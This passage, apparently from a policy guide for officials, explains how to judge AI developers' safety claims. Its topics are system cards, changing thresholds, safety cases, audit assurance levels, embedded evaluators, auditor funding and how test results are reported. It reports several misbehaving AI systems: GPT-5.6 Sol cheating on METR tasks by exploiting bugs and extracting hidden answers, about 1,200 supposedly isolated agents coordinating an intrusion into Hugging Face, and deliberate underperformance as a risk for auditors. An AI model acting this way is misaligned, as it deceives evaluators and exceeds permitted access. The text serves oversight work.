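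Finally, a company may protect its public product well but its own systems badly. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries reporting by The New York Times, says that independent researchers found bugs through which they could read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and other flaws that would have exposed the company's code and users' chats. The researchers said that OpenAI at first disregarded them, while the company said it acted on such flaws immediately. Testing ChatGPT's answers would not have revealed any of these bugs. Claim 2 in the invented dossier has the same weakness, because a thief who copied Model A's weights could run the model without the filter.

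Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole, though they admit that this is hard. If an audit covers only one part of the company, they want the auditor to list the assumptions under which that part represents the rest. An official can ask for this list in almost any meeting. For Model A, the list might begin with "no customer has a version with a weaker filter".

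### Sorting the conclusions of a real system card

Most conclusions in the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card combine claims that an outsider with suitable access could test with claims that depend on Anthropic's judgement.

| Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5.5 | What an outsider could check | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| It matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card | The scores, by running the tests again | Whether the tests cover the attacks that matter |
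| Its cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5 | The two policies and the filters' settings | Very little |
| As an agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested | The refusal rates, by running the tests again | How far the production safeguards make up for this |
| Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | The record of the search and the definition of "critical" | Whether the search was thorough enough |
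| AI has not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of Anthropic's development | The company's internal measures | How much of any acceleration to attribute to AI |
| It has the capabilities that Anthropic associates with making known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones | The scores, and how little they differ from those of Mythos 5.1 | Whether its remaining weaknesses keep it below the threshold for novel weapons |
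| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | The individual tests behind the assessment | The step from those tests to "low" |

The easiest conclusions to check are those that compare one model with another on a named test. The conclusions that would matter most to an official concern novel weapons and catastrophic harm, and these depend most on judgement. Relying on judgement is not in itself a fault, because nobody can measure the rate of an event that has never happened. An auditor can still ask Anthropic which findings would have led it to write "moderate" instead of "low". If nobody at the company can name one, no evidence could have refuted the conclusion.

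Some of the outside support also covers less than it appears to. Anthropic says that external testing was consistent with its finding on the acceleration of AI research. METR (2026) carried out a preliminary evaluation before release, using five tasks and ten business days of access for its capability tests. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

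METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and that its summary does not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved it. None of this undermines METR's answers to its two questions, but those answers do not support the claim about misalignment.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, names METR as an outside evaluator and in the next sentence reports the model's record result on an alignment test. A reader could easily miss that Anthropic ran that test itself. Anthropic acknowledges that its alignment testing still has limits.

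Even the measurable part of the finding on AI research may be weaker than the table suggests. In *Claude Opus 5*, which is about an earlier model, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", meaning that models already scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. He thought the company was relying on impressions instead. If the tests were still saturated for Opus 5.5, an auditor who repeated them would confirm the scores but learn very little about whether the model had reached the threshold.

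### Criteria that the developer wrote and can rewrite

A claim can also become true because the developer changed the criterion. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

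A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the lead to a less careful one. But the change makes the auditor's work much harder. To find a breach of the old promise, an auditor only had to establish that Anthropic had continued development without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the auditor must also decide whether Anthropic had a significant lead. Anthropic's own files cannot settle that, because the answer depends partly on models that its competitors have not released.

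Version 3.3 later changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, explains that the threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people who want to make such weapons, and now covers only models that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". He calls this a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to cross. He also objects that the Opus 4.8 system card described the change as a clarification, although the policy itself correctly called it a revision.

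The new wording affects how Anthropic judges its models. In the Opus 5.5 card, the company explains its conclusion on novel weapons by pointing to failures that limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. That reasoning addresses the new test but would not settle the old one, because a model might fall well short of a leading specialist and still help someone significantly. An official who compared this conclusion with one from before the revision would be looking at results judged against different thresholds.

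Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. They learn more about how a weapon might be made, and they discover that old tests no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI also expects to update its governance framework as its processes and the law change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section listing policy changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. That section helps auditors, but a reader who sees only the conclusions will not know that the thresholds changed.

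The invented developer could do the same with claim 1. If it raised its biological threshold a week before release, the claim could go from false to true without any change to Model A. The dossier should therefore give the version and date of each criterion and also report the result under the previous wording. If Model A passes only under the new wording, officials can ask the developer to justify the revision.

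### Safety cases and the Nimrod warning

A *safety case* is meant to explain why Model A's remaining risk is acceptable, which even four well-made claims don't do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers and argues that they should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

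In a safety case for Model A, the main claim might be that the public chatbot does not create an unacceptable risk of a biological attack. Claim 1 would support it, because a model with little dangerous knowledge can't help an attacker much. If claim 1 failed, the argument would depend on claim 2 and on the security of the weights. The developer would then have to show that 99 per cent was high enough for a model with that knowledge. Setting out these steps lets a critic see which of them the main claim depends on most.

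Anthropic's August Risk Report contains an argument of this form. Its section on misalignment divides the argument into eight numbered claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models might recognize that they are being tested (*evaluation awareness*) more often than Anthropic believes. An auditor can challenge the claims one at a time, but many of them use "unlikely" or "somewhat likely" instead of a figure that a test could contradict. The seventh claim, that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, would be especially hard to refute, since an auditor would have to find a threat that everyone at Anthropic had overlooked.

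OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI can easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

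*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜, describes how the process would work. A safety case would cover the training itself, the measures that contain the model, and live monitoring. A colleague outside the group that wrote it would then look for weaknesses, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would review the result, and any of them could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the argument was valid. If someone later found a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would start a plan to pause every affected run.

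By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they leave out internal and external deployment. The people with a veto all work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought a company that fully carried it out would be far ahead of current practice.

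The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for this type of aircraft the year before. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Instead, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

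AI developers can fall into the same habit. Anthropic bases its claim that its models have no severe hidden misalignment partly on its experience with earlier models. This experience is legitimate evidence, and Anthropic offers three other supports for the claim. But a long record without disaster also reassured the Nimrod's engineers, and new AI models differ from their predecessors much more than one Nimrod differed from another.

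Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod is an example of what happens when people write one badly. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind their authors to look for danger. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. OpenAI's dissent report reflects similar thinking, because one person has the job of attacking the argument.

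The reply is persuasive about the format, but the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which signed off BAE Systems' work without checking it properly. An official who receives a safety case with a dissent report or an auditor's signature should therefore ask for one objection that made the developer change the argument or the model.

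## How an independent audit differs from the developer's own tests

The developer of Model A might test it itself, hire an outside tester, ask an outsider to review its risk report, undergo a full audit, or give the model to a government agency for testing. The same score could deserve a different amount of trust from officials in each case, because different people would have chosen the questions, seen the raw results and decided what to publish.

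| Arrangement | Who picks the questions | Who sees the raw results | Who pays | Who can stop publication | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | What the staff found and chose to report |
| Outside tester hired by the developer | Tester, within a scope agreed with the developer | Tester, and often the developer | Usually the developer | Often the developer, depending on the contract | What one version did under the conditions of the test |
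| Outside review of a risk report | Developer writes the argument; reviewer looks for weaknesses | Developer; reviewer sees what the developer shares | Developer, donors or the reviewer | Depends on the contract; the developer can usually redact | Whether the argument holds if the evidence is accurate |
| Full audit | Auditor, working from stated criteria | Auditor, including unpublished records | Usually the developer | Ideally nobody, though the developer may redact secrets | Whether the company met the criteria, at a stated level of assurance |
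| Government test | Agency, often by agreement with the developer | Agency | Taxpayers | Agency | What the model can do in the fields that the agency tested |

Individual contracts may differ from the table. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually negotiate terms with each tester separately and keep them confidential. An official should therefore ask for the terms on scope, payment and publication along with the report.

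The first claim in the invented dossier is that Model A stays below the threshold for help with biological weapons. If the developer's staff report a low score, a reader knows only what they found with the effort they chose to make. If a hired tester gets a similar score, the reader can be somewhat more confident in the claim, at least for that version of the model. A reviewer can judge whether the score supports the claim but usually has to accept the score as reported.

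An auditor can also check when the developer set the threshold, and whether it ran tests that it left out of the dossier. Government specialists with classified knowledge of weapons might ask harder questions than anyone else, but they would probably not investigate how the developer chose its threshold.

### What developers do better

Developers' own tests are often the most thorough. Their staff know how the system works, can test it throughout training and can examine its internals when a result seems odd. Outside auditors rarely get more than a few weeks, and they have far less computing power and fewer people.

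Brundage and colleagues list other obstacles for outsiders. The developer may limit how many requests they can send, its software may fail after hours of testing, or a model update partway through may invalidate earlier results. A developer that finds no dangerous ability after months of trying may therefore have better evidence than an outsider who finds none in ten days.

A developer's unfavorable findings about its own model are also fairly credible. Anthropic, for example, had no obvious reason to exaggerate when it reported that Opus 5.5, without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than other models.

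Favorable results from a developer's own tests are harder to trust, because the developer also wants to release the model on time. Brundage and colleagues warn that managers may press safety staff to narrow a test or approve a model early, and that close coworkers may stop voicing doubts. An outside auditor who works with several developers can also notice when one lacks a precaution that the others take.

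The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, accepts that outsiders can confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise that a company lacks. But it recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", which lets each developer decide when it needs one.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors offer two levels of assurance. For *limited assurance*, they mostly question managers and look for inconsistent figures, then report that nothing they saw suggests the accounts are wrong. For *reasonable assurance*, they test the records, for instance by asking a bank to confirm a balance, and state that in their opinion the accounts are fair. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, although the public often takes it for one.

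The fourth claim about Model A, that every internal deployment received the required review, could be audited at either level of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor might read the developer's list of deployments and interview the person who keeps it. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would sample deployments from the computing records and look for a dated review of each one.

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The levels reflect how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues estimated the dates and costs below in January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

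| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities; some attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; looking for deliberate underperformance; confirming that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, given investment in methods and the protection of secrets | $1 million or more |
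| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to sites | Several independent teams; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

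The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors at these two levels can catch mistakes. At AAL-1 they might find a dangerous ability that appears in standard tests, or an obvious gap between a company's policy and its documents. At AAL-2 they might also find that staff reported only the favourable tests or ignored the policy.

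At both levels, however, auditors are unlikely to catch a company that deliberately deceives them. At AAL-1 they take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively hiding anything.

Suppose Model A's developer secretly kept a second version without safeguards for its own engineers. An AAL-1 auditor would almost certainly not learn of it, and an AAL-2 auditor would find it only if it appeared in the sampled records. An AAL-3 auditor would compare all the computing power the company used with the work it declared, and would have a good chance of noticing the difference.

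AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, in which inspectors assume that the other side may cheat. The paper suggests that governments might need this level to check an agreement between the United States and China. In January it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. An audit at the levels now practicable probably won't settle whether a developer is lying, so officials who suspect this will need help from whistleblowers or from investigators with legal powers.

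### What the auditor can see

With *black-box* access, an auditor can send requests to a model and read its answers. The auditor can then measure how many prohibited requests Model A's filter blocks. The auditor can also find a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out, because the result depends on how well the auditor elicits the model's abilities.

*Grey-box* access adds a partial view of how the model reached its answer. It may include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, or the probabilities it gave to different words. If Model A failed a biology test on purpose, its answers alone would suggest that it didn't know the subject, but an auditor who could read its reasoning might find a plan to do badly.

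*White-box* access lets an auditor examine the model's weights, architecture and activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request). An auditor can use these to look for knowledge or aims that are not stated in the model's output. These methods are still immature, so a search that finds nothing does not show that the model has no such knowledge or aims.

None of this would show whether Model A's developer reviewed its internal deployments. To check that, an auditor needs what Brundage and colleagues call *outside-the-box* access, to material such as logs, source code, training data and internal documents. They also include in this category "helpful-only" models, which the developer has trained to answer without refusing. Testers need these models to measure dangerous knowledge, because a refusal does not reveal whether the model could have answered.

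At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. Such labels can mislead, so an official should ask the testers exactly what they saw. For example, Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 access black-box, although it includes the chain of thought, which they elsewhere count as grey-box.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented outside reviews of a developer's risk reports are METR's reviews of Anthropic. The first of Anthropic's reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by other Anthropic staff and one by METR.

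For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. METR could therefore judge whether the company had removed anything that readers needed, which an outsider with only the public version cannot do. METR agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment, but it mostly examined Anthropic's own test results and descriptions of safeguards, so its agreement depends on their accuracy.

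In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. Anthropic changed the report during the review, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, each with an appendix on the review process and how the two reviews differed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

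METR expected Anthropic to publish something close to the later version, though possibly with different wording. Officials should therefore check that the report they have is the version the outside reviewer examined.

The third case ended in disagreement. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report included a section on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and later reviewed a revised version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR still did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the wording of its questions, and said that it is generally difficult to get accurate answers to such surveys.

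METR's objection is good evidence of its independence, because METR published a verdict that the developer would not have wanted. An official dealing with an unfamiliar reviewer could ask for a similar example. The objection does not mean that the risk was high, since the developer's conclusion could be true even if the argument for it was weak.

METR had less control over publication in a wider study. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' chains of thought, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR published. Readers of the public report cannot tell whether a company withheld evidence because it was confidential or because it was embarrassing.

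METR also investigates incidents. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, documented the incident. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

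Nobody could have learned this by testing a public chatbot. METR proposes investigating such incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. But investigators can study only incidents that someone has noticed, so their reports give little idea of how many went undetected.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and to give the evaluators access like an employee's.

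OpenAI had already tried a limited version of an independent audit. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed on site.

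The researchers found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI later said that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so officials have to rely on OpenAI's statement.

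Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which it announced on 15 October, gives the evaluators much more freedom. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at the company and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive.

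The six evaluators cannot see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers. They normally cannot see the models' architecture either, because Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak it. Their access is very broad, but these limits mean it is not white-box access in the strict sense.

Anthropic gave independent researchers employee-level access and compared this to how regulators place examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the comparison counts against the company, because banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice, and six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He is right that six people are too few for a full audit, but they can still investigate a few questions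 thoroughly, provided they tell readers which ones they did not reach.

Anthropic's outside evaluators have different rights, so some may be freer than others to criticise the company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. In October, METR was the only organisation in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

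OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and can talk to only some staff. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, less than METR had proposed. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so a claim like the invented developer's fourth would go untested.

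The publication terms also differ between the four. Apollo, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which limits the company's ability to hide a finding. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

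Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Weeks before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make staff interviews poor evidence whatever the reason for the dismissals.

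### Minimum conditions for outside testers

Testers have begun to set their own conditions. METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard is called AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues and SecureBio describe it, the standard includes these conditions:

- The tester has enough access and resources for the work.
- The tester chooses the methods and decides what counts as failure.
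- Payment does not depend on the result.
- The tester discloses conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

To meet the first condition, SecureBio says that before a release it tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It has also published its own reports independently of the developer, for example on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its work there. Although SecureBio helped write the standard, its terms still differ between developers.

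The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU, issued best-practice guidance for outside evaluators in July. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on how independent and how qualified evaluators should be. Until officials have binding rules, they can ask a tester whether it meets the forum's four conditions.

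### Who pays the auditor

Auditors have failed before when they depended on their clients. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Brundage and colleagues recount that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped design, and it had a strong financial reason to keep Enron as a client.

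The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted such consulting and led to a public board that inspects auditors' work. The board's inspectors still find careless audits, however, and companies still pay their auditors. In Germany, the payments company Wirecard had its accounts approved by its auditor for years. It collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion in cash turned out to be missing. Brundage and colleagues treat both scandals as warnings about auditors who rely on a few large clients.

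AI auditors will find it hard to avoid relying on the developers they audit. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and charged them equally, would get nearly 17 per cent of its fees from each. Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers needs their permission to see the next model.

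Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is in a position closer to Arthur Andersen's. Anthropic pays for the work, and had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). A harsh report could damage a business that Accenture is trying to build. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. No evidence has emerged that the partnership has influenced Accenture's findings, but officials should ask what else a developer buys from its auditor.

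Insurers, customers or a regulator could pay for the audit instead of the developer. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund to which all frontier developers would contribute, starting with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. A common fund would make an assessor less afraid of losing one client. But the forum represents the same developers, so someone else would need to choose the assessors. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well such schemes work and do not recommend a particular one.

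Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Brundage and colleagues, the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing certify 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator, but in internal surveys 39 per cent reported undue pressure from managers and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Congress limited self-certification in 2020. A government that accepts a developer's own tests as the official check on a model would make a similar mistake.

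### Private auditors or government testers

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They argue that private firms can pay higher salaries, hire faster and keep up with new models. They also worry that a government that both regulated and audited AI companies could use an investigation to punish a political opponent. In their plan, the government would approve the standards, and a public body like the one that inspects financial auditors could bar auditors who did poor work.

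Government testers do not need a developer's fees, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons that a private firm may never see. Lack of capacity is a weaker objection to government testing than it first appears. By Brundage and colleagues' own count, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has at most about 50 employees and Apollo about 20. But the American institute has far less, and most governments have nothing comparable.

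Government testers also have weaknesses. In Britain and the United States they still need developers' consent, and they usually publish little. They concentrate on what models can do and seldom examine how a company makes decisions.

Government specialists and private auditors are suited to checking different claims. For Model A, government specialists would be the better judges of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A private auditor with several months inside the company would be better able to match hundreds of internal deployments with their reviews. The government would still need experts who could reopen some of the auditor's files and repeat the checks, because supervisors who cannot do the work themselves may approve whatever they receive.

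## Reading test results on dangerous capabilities and safeguards

If a dossier reports that Model A scored 52 per cent on a biology test, or that its filter blocked 99.4 per cent of dangerous requests, the reader needs to know how the testers got the number. A model can pass or fail the same test depending on which version they used, how hard they tried and what they counted as a success.

### What a test report has to disclose

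In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria, and readers can mark whether a developer's report meets each one fully, partly or not at all. It covers only benchmarks, but most of its criteria also suit other tests. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends that the design, scoring and difficulty of cyber tests be clear and ideally open to inspection. The table lists the items officials need most, nearly all of which appear in STREAM.

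| What the report should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | The testers may have used an earlier, less capable version |
| Which safeguards were on | A refusal can look like ignorance |
| Elicitation effort: prompts, tools, computing budget, hours of work | A low score may mean only that the testers gave up early |
| The number of questions and of attempts | One lucky or unlucky run can pass for a typical one |
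| The scoring rule, and who or what did the grading | The score can change although the model has not |
| A human baseline: who took the test and how they did | Nobody can tell whether 52 per cent is a beginner's score or an expert's |
| Excluded results, with reasons | The developer may have dropped the runs it disliked |
| The score that would cause concern, and when the developer fixed it | The developer can choose the score after seeing the result |

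McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows roughly what an attacker could get from the model after defeating them. However, the training that stops a model from refusing can also make it less capable. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, a version with safeguards scored higher than one without. A low score from a model without safeguards may therefore understate the worst case.

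The format of the answers also affects the scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a SecureBio test in which models must find faults in virology procedures. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent.

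Anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one. But the easier version of the test may have been too saturated to show a difference between them. OpenAI was not necessarily hiding anything, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but left out human scores. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did. Even so, an official can learn much more from it than from a comparison with earlier models alone.

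Reed and colleagues graded three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time. None gave a sample question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's capabilities, or concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusions about the model. Officials can ask for these details when they receive a new report.

If a developer says some of these details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM allows it to show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's confirmation in the report. An official who is told that details can't be disclosed can therefore ask which independent party has seen them.

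STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could earn full marks by accurately describing a bad test, though readers could then at least see that the test was bad.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

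METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task forbade. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then had to decide what to do with those attempts.

| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
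| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

Each rule has some merit. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest engineering work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about cyberattacks might count at least some of it as success, because finding an unintended way in is part of an attacker's skill. Discarding the attempts avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

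METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, so a briefing slide that read "independent evaluators measured 11 hours" would be badly misleading, though accurate.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

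### Why "it did" is stronger than "it could not"

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. Britain's AISI tests models on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". To take over the network, an attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

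One complete run is enough to show that the model can carry out the attack, despite the seven failures. If AISI had stopped after three attempts, a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would have had about a one-in-three chance of failing all of them, and the testers might have reported that it could not carry out the attack.

A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent intervals for the true success rates are wide, at about 7 to 65 per cent for the earlier version and about 26 to 88 per cent for the newer one. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The newer version also solved a second network, which no model had solved before,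 in 3 of 10 attempts. This is stronger evidence than the rise from three to six for AISI's view that the model had improved.

AISI's tests could overstate or understate what a model can do. The networks were small and had nobody defending them, and the model started with access to the network, so a success does not show that it could break into a well-defended company. AISI also limited models to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and found that they would probably have done better with more. A failure therefore shows only what the model could not do within that limit.

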